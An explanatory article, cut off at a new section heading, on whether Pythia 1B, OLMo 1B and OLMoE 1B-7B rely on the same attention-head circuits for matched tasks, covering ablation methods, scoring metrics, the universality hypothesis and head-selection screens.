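# Do language models from different families use the same attention circuits for the same task?

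## Attention heads, circuits and the claim that models share them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current ones are transformers, which use units called attention heads to copy information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these networks, often by finding circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out one particular behaviour. When researchers find a circuit in one model, they can ask whether a model from another family, with a different architecture and training recipe, uses the same kind of heads for the same task.

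The text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran 500 prompts of this form through Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each model scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of the prompts. Xu then disabled each model's previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. In Pythia, the share of prompts with the right name as the top prediction fell by 82 percentage points, from 90.4% to about 8%. That share rose by 6 points in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. These prompts are part of a larger experiment, the four-task panel, which tests the same three models on four tasks.

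To judge a result like this one, a reader needs to know what a head contributes to the network and what the score counts.

### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,304 entries in OLMo and OLMoE). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in all three panel models. The vectors then pass through 16 layers.

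*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer predicts the next token, and later circuit research relies on this description. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the embedding and to which every component adds its output. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probability of each possible next token.

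A model with no layers could use only the current token. It might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but at the word "to" it could not use the name "Mary" from a dozen words earlier. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another, so circuit research on tasks like this one starts with them.

Because the outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum in place. But later layers then compute from the altered sum, so the effect of the removal includes any resulting changes in what those layers do.

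### The two halves of an attention head

Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. A head has four weight matrices, for queries (Q), keys (K), values (V) and output (O). Leaving out a scaling constant, it computes:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of [Q x(i)] · [K x(j)]

output at i = O × the sum over j of A(i, j) V x(j)

The first line determines where the head attends. It compares the query from position i with the key from each position j up to and including i, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. The second line determines what the head writes. It averages the value vectors using those weights, applies the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to is separable from what it reads there and how it writes that information.

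An attention pattern is a regularity in the weights A. In a previous-token head, nearly all the weight at position i falls on position i − 1, whatever the words are. Researchers usually pick out heads for a circuit by these patterns, so they examine the first line of the computation and ignore the second. Suppose two heads both put 90% of their weight on "Mary" when the model reaches the final "to". One may write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary", and the other may write one that lowers it. This difference doesn't appear in their attention patterns, so detecting it requires an intervention or a study of V and O.

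### Feed-forward blocks and mixtures of experts

Every layer also contains a feed-forward block, often called an MLP. It applies a non-linear transformation to the vector at each position separately and adds the result to the residual stream. It can change the information that attention heads have brought to a position, but it doesn't move information between positions.

Feed-forward blocks are harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits with an automated method that scores heads and feed-forward blocks together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the blocks were about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A circuit made only of heads, like those in the four-task panel, therefore probably explains only part of how a model does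 its task.

In a dense model every token passes through all the feed-forward weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, use 64 experts in each layer and activate 8:

block output = the sum over the 8 chosen experts of p(e) × E(e, x)

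Here p(e) is the probability that the router assigns to expert e, and E(e, x) is that expert's output for the vector x. The model has 6.9 billion parameters but uses 1.3 billion of them on any one token, which is why its name includes "1B-7B". Routing does not apply to the attention heads, which all run on every token, as in a dense model. Disabling heads is therefore a comparable test in both kinds of model, even though the blocks between the heads differ.

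### Disabling a head

Ablation means disabling a component, such as an attention head, and measuring how the model's output changes. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a batch of prompts.

The choice between mean and zero ablation matters when part of a head's output is constant. Suppose that along some direction a head writes 5 on half the prompts and 7 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces both values with 6, which removes the difference between prompts but keeps the average that later layers normally receive. Zero ablation removes that average too, so later layers get an input unlike anything they had in training, and some of the damage may come from that shift rather than from losing the information the head carried.

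The four-task panel uses mean ablation. Its companion method paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), uses zero ablation on the same three models, so the sizes of the drops in the two papers are not directly comparable. The choice of ablation does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani reached the same findings when they repeated their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

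Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs as little as possible but has a different correct answer. In the example above, the corrupted prompt could end "Mary gave a book to", which makes "John" correct. The experimenter then runs the clean prompt again and replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the model's answer moves towards "John", that head carries information about who gave the book. The part of the head's output that is the same in both runs doesn't change, so the effect comes only from what differs between the two prompts. The drawback is the compute required, since each component needs its own run.

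Removing heads can do harm whichever heads they are, so ablation studies also disable randomly chosen heads for comparison.

### Two ways to score the damage

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token is the model's most probable next token. Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a named wrong one, here the other person in the sentence, averaged over the prompts. They can come apart, as in this invented example:

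| Next token | Logit before ablation | Logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary (correct) | 15 | 13 |
| John (wrong name) | 11 | 12 |
| the | 10 | 10 |
| **Mary minus John** | **4** | **1** |

"Mary" is the top answer in both columns, so top-1 accuracy doesn't change. But the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, which means "Mary" goes from about 55 times as likely as "John" to less than 3 times as likely. Similarly, in the four-task panel, one ablation in OLMoE cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but changed top-1 accuracy by less than a point.

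Top-1 accuracy can also fall while the logit difference stays the same. If the logit of "the" rose to 16 and the names stayed at 15 and 11, the model's top prediction would be wrong, but the logit difference would still be 4. OLMoE often makes this kind of error even without ablation. Its top-1 accuracy on the name task is only 58.6%, because a function word or punctuation mark outscores both names on about 41% of prompts.

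In the opening case, OLMoE already scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts before the ablation, so it had almost no room to get better at choosing between the two people. Nearly all of the 26-point gain must therefore come from prompts where the right name overtook a top-ranked token other than the two names. This makes the gain poor evidence that the previous-token heads were interfering with identifying who received the book. The result still shows that OLMoE can do this task without those heads, since it ranks the right name first on about 85% of prompts after they are removed.

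### The three models in the panel

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | dense | dense | mixture of experts |
| Layers × heads per layer | 16 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 |
| Parameters used per token | about 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion (of 6.9) |
| Main training text | the Pile | Dolma 1.7 | DCLM |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 2 to 3 trillion | 5.1 trillion |

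Pythia 1B is one of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research on how models develop (*Pythia*, 2023). They trained it on the Pile, a curated collection of English-language datasets. Each layer runs its attention heads and feed-forward block in parallel, so the block cannot use the output of that layer's heads. The OLMo design runs them one after the other. Pythia 1B has half as many heads as OLMo or OLMoE but uses vectors of the same size, so each head is twice as wide. Disabling five heads removes about 4% of the heads in Pythia and 2% in OLMo or OLMoE.

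The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed OLMo 1B and, with outside partners, OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu describes OLMo 1B's training data as "DCLM-aligned", after DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages, and treats the two models as sharing their data. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) instead lists the institute's own Dolma 1.7 corpus. OLMoE's data overlaps with Dolma, but about 95% of OLMoE's data comes from DCLM. The sources also differ on how long OLMo 1B trained, with 3.05 trillion tokens in the model card and 2.05 trillion in Muennighoff and colleagues. The two models also differ in several training settings, one of which directly affects attention, since OLMoE normalises its queries and keys before comparing them and OLMo does not. No two models in the panel therefore differ in only one respect, and comparing OLMo with OLMoE cannot by itself isolate the effect of the experts.

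### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separate networks might share circuits predates this work on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied networks that classify images and made three claims. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations that respond to a meaningful property of the input. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

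They labelled all three claims speculative and called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, in several image networks with different architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. For proper evidence, they said, a researcher would have to characterise several features, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same structure of weights connects them in each model. This requires much more evidence than finding heads with similar attention patterns.

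Olah and colleagues thought that circuit research could continue if the universality hypothesis were false, but that it would have to change. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for those features in each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

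Researchers do much of their detailed circuit work on small models with public weights, because anyone can inspect those models and disable parts of them. The models that most people use are far larger, and many have private weights. Work on the small models is a guide to the large ones if circuits carry over, but otherwise a finding about Pythia 1B applies only to that model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ask whether even two models with the same architecture and training data would end up with the same heads if they started from different random weights. In the four-task panel, Xu argues that if the differences between its models persist at 70 billion parameters and beyond, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis. The panel cannot show whether the differences persist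 at that scale, because none of its models uses more than about 1.3 billion parameters per token.

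## What would count as the same circuit in two models

Whether a circuit carries over from one model to another depends on what "the same circuit" means. Two models can use heads that attend in the same way but are in different layers, or can give identical answers by different methods. The levels in this table run roughly from strictest to loosest.

| What the models share | Evidence that would show it |
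|---|---|
| Head index | The head with the same layer and head number does the same job in both models |
| Relative depth | Heads with the same job lie the same fraction of the way through the layers |
| Attention-pattern type | Both models have heads with the same attention pattern, and the task depends on them in both |
| Connections between heads | In both models, blocking the path from one type of head to another changes the answer |
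| Algorithm | Both models compute the same intermediate results, and altering one of these changes the answer as the algorithm predicts |
| Input-output behaviour | Both models give the same answers to the same prompts |

### Head numbers and depth

A head's index consists of its layer number and its number within the layer. The second number is only a label. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 1 and 2 would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The original and the edited copy would agree at every level except index.

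Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect head numbers to match between separately trained models. They sometimes match by chance. In the four-task panel, Xu listed the five heads in each model that best fit a pattern of attending to the giver's name, and head 1 of layer 12 is on the list for both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. The shared head number is a coincidence, though the shared layer might mean something, since both models have 16 layers.

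Layer numbers are more informative than head numbers because a head can only use the output of earlier layers. When models have different numbers of layers, researchers can compare relative depth, matching layer 6 of 12 with layer 12 of 24.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains have the same cells. They compare cells by function, connections, gene expression and other properties. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for doing the same with language models:

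- functional: the components do the same job
- developmental: they appear at similar points in training
- positional: they occupy similar layers, in absolute or relative terms
- relational: they interact with other components in similar ways
- configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights

In the plain-language account *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott treats the functional axis as the minimum standard and gives the example of two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits correspond, but circuits can do the same job without agreeing on those axes.

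Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on "1-back" heads, another name for previous-token heads. The test used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions trained from different random seeds, which set the initial weights. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through 16 saved checkpoints of each of the 36 models and computed a score for every head:

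1-back score = the average of A(i, i − 1) over all positions i after the first

Here A is the attention weight, so a score of 0.8 means the head puts, on average, 80% of its attention on the previous token. Trott tracked the highest score of any head in each model through training.

The score consistently rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size trained with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks.

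The location was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. So two models with the same architecture and training data can have heads with the same type of attention pattern at different depths. The positions varied more across model sizes, though the scores tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers.

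The correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. Each trajectory starts low, rises once and stays high, so any two that rise at about the same step will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and didn't disable them, so the study doesn't show that they do the same job in different seeds. Trott names this as a key limitation.

### Connections between heads

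Induction heads show why connections between heads matter. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. At "Smith", a previous-token head in an early layer records that the token before was "Mary". At the second "Mary", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies "Smith". It can only do this if it reads what the earlier head wrote. An experimenter can test the connection by altering the previous-token head's output only where the induction head reads it and checking whether the prediction changes.

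Attention patterns and connections can vary independently, so the order of the levels is only rough. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both contain previous-token heads, but performance on the name task depends on them only in Pythia. This suggests that later components rely on these heads in Pythia but not in OLMo. If so, the two models share this type of head but differ in what it connects to.

### Testing for the same algorithm

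Algorithms are harder to compare than attention patterns because researchers usually have to work out what each model is doing first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids this step. To compare two models, they alter components of one that play no part in the task, so the resulting variant should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether the variant's internal vectors are more similar to those of the original or the second model, measuring similarity by how closely a linear transformation can turn one set of vectors into the other. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer to each of them about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer to its original.

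Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Variants of one procedure share an algorithm but differ in their internal connections, while sorting and counting networks share only their behaviour. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

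Sun and Toneva then applied the test to predicting who receives an object, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between families was 0.13. This fits earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across Pythia sizes.

The result is some of the most direct evidence that two families solve the same language task differently. It depends on those earlier studies, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits reported there to decide which components they could safely alter. The two families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their internal vectors less alike even if they used the same algorithm. Results from the 600 networks cannot rule this out, because those networks all derive from hand-written programs.

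### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis can be true in a weak form even if its strong form is false. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished the two in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they all follow some common principles, but the features and circuits that implement those principles in any one model are partly arbitrary.

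They studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, such as the numbers 0 to 11 with clock addition, where 8 + 6 = 2. They proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. It relies on a representation, written ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Given a and b, the network:

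1. looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b)
2. multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab)
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c

When c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and the score works out as:

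score of c = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 12)

The whole number k determines which representation the network uses. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the correct answer, 2, gets the highest score, 2.0, with either k = 1 or k = 5. But the wrong answer 3 scores 1.73 with k = 1 and −1.73 with k = 5. Two networks with these values of k use the same algorithm and choose the same answer, but their internal features differ.

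Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. All the networks appeared to use the algorithm. The researchers also trained networks from 50 seeds on one group, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the choice of representations varied from seed to seed. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more, and they did not always learn the simplest ones. The researchers concluded that the evidence supported weak universality and counted against strong universality, so studying one network is not enough to know the circuits in another.

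*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) later disputed the algorithm itself, arguing that the networks instead use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, but the paper reports no sign of matrix multiplication beyond one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had ablated the parts that should matter under their algorithm and seen performance collapse. A successful ablation test can therefore fail to settle which algorithm a network uses, even when the network is small enough to examine completely.

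Whether two models count as using the same circuit also depends on how detailed the description of their algorithms is. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two different algorithms in networks trained on clock-style (modular) addition. Which one a network learns depends partly on its width and the strength of its attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines both kinds of network and concludes that, despite low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

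### Different circuits, same computation

A difference between two extracted circuits may not reflect any difference in how a model works. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this "phantom specialization". They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target.

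The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands, from rarer to very common words, and a control condition that mixed them. For each model and condition, they extracted a circuit three times with fresh prompts, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method starts with all the connections between heads and feed-forward blocks, tests them one at a time with activation patching, and drops those that barely affect the output.

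In Pythia-1.4B, most of the mismatch between circuits from different word-frequency bands was noise in the method. Two such circuits shared on average only 37% of the connections that appeared in either one, but two extractions from the same band shared only 38%. A small effect of word frequency remained in all five models, and in the four larger ones the circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger.

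Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a transfer test to find out whether these differences mattered. They began with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those labelled as specific to one band. If these connections did something special for rare words, they should help much more on rare words than on common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the band-specific connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band.

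The connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B and 71% in Pythia-70M. Those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in the four larger models. The smallest model was too inaccurate on the task for a stable estimate. So counting only the connections shared by every circuit greatly understates what the circuits have in common. If a model has several routes that work equally well, each extraction can keep a different one, and few connections will appear in every circuit.

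The interchange test did not depend on the extracted circuits. The researchers ran a model on a prompt from one band, replaced its residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The swaps worked best late in the network, in several models at or near the last layer. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so the test is better evidence that the models store the answer in a common form than that they compute it the same way.

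The transfer test is stronger evidence because the researchers confirmed that it can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Direct ablations showed that six of the models used separate components for the two rules. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The researchers also repeated the transfer test on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, where the gain on other bands was 94% to 99% of the gain on the original band.

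All these comparisons are between circuits within one model. Nobody can run the same transfer test between Pythia and OLMo, because a connection in one has no counterpart with the same index in the other. The study therefore doesn't show that different families share a computation. But it found mismatched lists of connections even when the model, task and frequency band were the same, so a mismatch is weak evidence that two circuits compute different things.

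### What matched-task screens test

A screen is a rule that selects heads whose attention fits a pattern the task seems to need. In a matched-task comparison like the four-task panel, a researcher gives several models the same prompts, applies the same screens and ablates the selected heads. If ablating the heads chosen by one screen affects task performance in one model but not in another, the models differ in the type of attention pattern the task depends on.

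This test is in the middle of the table. It doesn't require the selected heads to match in index or depth. It also doesn't identify their connections, because ablating a head removes its output for every later component at once. Keeping whole components can give very different results from keeping specific connections. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core than when they kept only the core connections.

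The test also does not settle whether two models use the same algorithm. Suppose both models find the name that occurs only once in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and copy it. In one model, the final head attends to "Mary" directly. In the other, an earlier head has already copied "Mary" into the position of "and", and the final head attends there. A screen for attention to the recipient's name would select the final head in the first model and miss it in the second, although both models follow the same algorithm at this level of description. To tell such cases apart, a researcher would have to measure what information the heads read and write, which Xu did not do in the panel.

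## Matching the task and choosing heads by what they attend to

A matched-task comparison can go wrong before anyone disables a head, because the models may not be doing the same task, or the rule for selecting heads may pick different kinds of heads in different models.

### The same prompts for every model

The four-task panel builds its prompts by filling fixed templates from word lists. With example words filled in, they look like this:

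| Task | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any two-digit number above 32 |
| Successor | Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday | Saturday |
| City task | Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in | Paris |

Every word on the lists is a single token in all three tokenizers, which keeps the important words at the same positions. If "Nairobi" were one token in Pythia and two in OLMo, every later word would be one position later in OLMo, and OLMo would only have to predict the first piece of the city's name. In the greater-than prompts, counting from 0, the last two digits of the starting year are always at position 7 and the model always answers at position 11. Xu left out years starting with 19 because all three tokenizers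 merge those digits with the ones that follow.

This matching was probably easier than it would be for most pairs of families. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the first OLMo models use a modified version of the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, and Pythia's tokenizer belongs to the same family. Muennighoff and colleagues also count OLMoE's training data in GPT-NeoX tokens. So the panel provides little evidence about models that split text in very different ways.

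Three of the tasks have 500 prompts each, and the successor task has 118. Each successor prompt shows five items and asks for the sixth. This allows 7 sequences of days, 12 of months, 5 of ordinals up to "tenth" and 94 of numbers up to 99, so about 80% of the successor prompts are number sequences.

The models also have to be able to do the task, since ablation can't locate the heads behind an ability that a model lacks. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, failed this check on the name task. It scored the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, when guessing would give 50%. The panel models had these top-1 accuracies before any ablation:

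| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Greater-than | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Successor | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| City task | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |

The models are well matched on greater-than and successor but not on the city task. Pythia can do the city task to some extent, since it scores the right city above the other one on 73% of prompts. But a 30-point drop in accuracy would remove most of Pythia's and only a third of OLMoE's.

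### The participation ratio

In the method paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ranks heads by how varied their outputs are and selects some of them by where they attend. Xu then ablates the selected heads and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads.

For the first step, Xu runs a model on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence is mostly filler, but it contains a random token A followed by a random token B, and it ends with A again, so the expected continuation is B. For each head, Xu stacks the 2,000 output vectors from the final position into a matrix and computes its singular values, written σ. These measure how strongly the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio, also known as the effective rank, is:

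p(i) = σ(i)² / the sum of all the σ²

participation ratio = exp(− the sum over i of p(i) log p(i))

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the shares p(i). Its exponential works as a count of the directions that the outputs use, as three invented heads show:

| Singular values | Shares p | Entropy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
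| 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 3 |

The ratio is 1 for a head that writes the same vector regardless of the text, and high for a head that copies something different from each sequence, because its outputs point in many directions. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Four of its heads had ratios of about 2 before the model learned the task and over 20 soon afterwards.

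The ratio doesn't depend on which token a head's information comes from. An induction head that copies B and a previous-token head that copies the token before the final A can both have high ratios, because both tokens change from one sequence to the next. Xu ranked the heads of a 124-million-parameter model by their ratios, summed over the course of training. Among the top 30 heads, 14 attended mainly to the current token, 9 were previous-token heads, 5 were induction heads and 2 fitted none of the standard patterns.

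Xu sums over training because a head's ratio can start high simply because the head is untrained. First-layer heads in the Pythia models start with ratios of about 60, since untrained attention is spread over the whole text, and end between 2 and 30. Ranking heads by how much their ratios changed would put these heads at the top.

In models the size of those in the panel, general-purpose heads from the first two layers dominate the ranking. Xu therefore applies the second step to every head in the model, so a screen can find a head regardless of its rank.

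### Selectivity and the six standard patterns

The second step measures how much attention a head pays to a chosen target. Xu uses six standard patterns. Take a text that contains "Mary Smith" and ends with a second "Mary":

| Pattern | Where the head attends from the second "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Induction | "Smith", the token after the earlier "Mary" |
| Previous-token | the token just before the second "Mary" |
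| Duplicate-token | the earlier "Mary" |
| First-token | the first token of the text |
| Self | the second "Mary" itself |
| Local | the tokens two to five places back |

The score for each pattern is a ratio called selectivity:

selectivity = attention to the target / (1 / (T − k))

T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. The denominator is roughly the attention each token would get if the head spread it evenly.

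Suppose a head puts 40% of its attention on the induction target, 55% on the first token and 5% on everything else at the end of a 256-token sequence. Its induction selectivity is 0.40 × 255 = 102, and its first-token selectivity is 0.55 × 255 = 140.

Xu assigns a head to the class in which it scores highest, provided that score is at least 30. A head joins the induction set if its induction selectivity is at least 50, whatever its class. It joins the previous-token set only if it belongs to the previous-token class and scores at least 100, because scores for this pattern are much higher. The invented head is a first-token head by class but also joins the induction set.

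The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, where ablating all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy on the repeated-token sequences to zero. In Xu's check on the panel models, ablating the heads above 50 caused at least 94% of the damage that ablating with a lower threshold could cause. When Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, replaced the induction target with random positions in Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of the scores was about 2, far below the threshold. A few random scores were in the hundreds, which can happen when a random position coincides with one that a head attends to strongly.

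The printed formula doesn't match the reported scores. With 256 tokens and one target, it can't give a score above 255, yet Xu reports about 98 million for Pythia 1B's strongest previous-token head. Xu appears to have divided by the head's measured attention to other positions instead, as in the paper's analysis of the 51-million-parameter model. The invented head gives each of the 254 tokens other than the first and the target about 0.02% of its attention, so if the measurement leaves out the first token, its induction selectivity is about 2,000 instead of 102. A head with 94% of its attention on the first token and only 1% on the target would then also pass the threshold of 50, so high selectivity doesn't guarantee that much of a head's attention is on the target.

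A class label also describes only what a head did on one kind of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text and found that a head's overall behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head, for example, links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. The panel's previous-token and induction heads are chosen on the artificial sequences but ablated on ordinary sentences, where they may behave differently.

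Screens can also miss heads that matter. One duplicate-token head in OLMoE never had an induction selectivity above 1 during training, but when Xu ablated it, accuracy on the repeated-token sequences fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Xu attributes this to the head finding the earlier occurrence of the token, a step towards copying what followed it.

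### Screens built for one task

The standard patterns don't cover everything the four tasks might need, so Xu added screens based on the prompts themselves:

- **Name task:** one screen looks for heads that attend more to the recipient's name than to the giver's. A second looks for the reverse, and requires at least 10% of the head's attention to be on the giver.
- **Greater-than:** attention from the final position to the last two digits of the starting year, relative to attention elsewhere.
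- **Successor:** attention from the last item to itself, relative to attention elsewhere.
- **City task:** attention to the city that goes with the name in the final sentence.

For each of these screens, Xu ablates the five highest-ranked heads. This rule returns five heads even if none fits the pattern well, whereas a threshold could return none or dozens. The highest-ranked successor head in OLMo puts 98% of its attention on the last item, while the highest-ranked one in Pythia puts 7% there and 91% on the previous token.

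The two rules also produce sets of different sizes:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task screen | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Previous-token set | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Induction set | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The previous-token set is 60% to 80% larger than a task set, so when ablating it does more damage, the extra heads may account for some of the difference. Xu compares each set with random sets of the same size, but the raw drops from a five-head set and an eight-head set still aren't directly comparable.

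### Why attention sinks contaminate the screens

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful. In most trained transformers it attends to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token receives 46.7% of all attention on average. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can't receive information from any other token. This makes it a stable place for surplus attention.

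At the threshold of 30, first-token heads make up 54% of all heads in Pythia 1B, 78% in OLMo 1B and 68% in OLMoE. Xu's paper on training gives slightly higher figures for the finished models (58%, 81% and 76%). None of the three models has a first-token head in its first two layers. In OLMo, at least 14 of the 16 heads in every layer from 2 to 14 are first-token heads. A screen that picks heads from those layers will therefore mostly pick first-token heads, whatever pattern it targets.

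Such a head can rank highly on a task screen while giving the target little attention, because the sink leaves so little for other positions that even a small amount stands out. Ablating the head then removes whatever it writes from the first token as well as anything it reads from the target. In Pythia, four of the five heads that the city screen selects are first-token heads, and ablating all five raises accuracy.

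The first token can also be part of the task. Many models place a special marker at the start of a text, but the words and full stops in the city prompts account for all 13 tokens, so the first token is a person's name. A head can attend to that name as an attention sink or because it uses the name, and its attention pattern doesn't show which.

Leaving first-token heads out of the screens would not solve the problem, because some of them do useful work. Many can be removed without much harm, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads with high sink scores consistently have little effect when ablated. But one head in Pythia 410M has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124, and Xu found that ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on the repeated-token sequences. The previous-token screen accepts only heads whose highest score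 is for the previous token, so it already excludes any head that does useful previous-token work but scores higher for the first token. This is most likely to happen in OLMo, where sinks are most common.

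## Testing selected heads against random heads from the same layers

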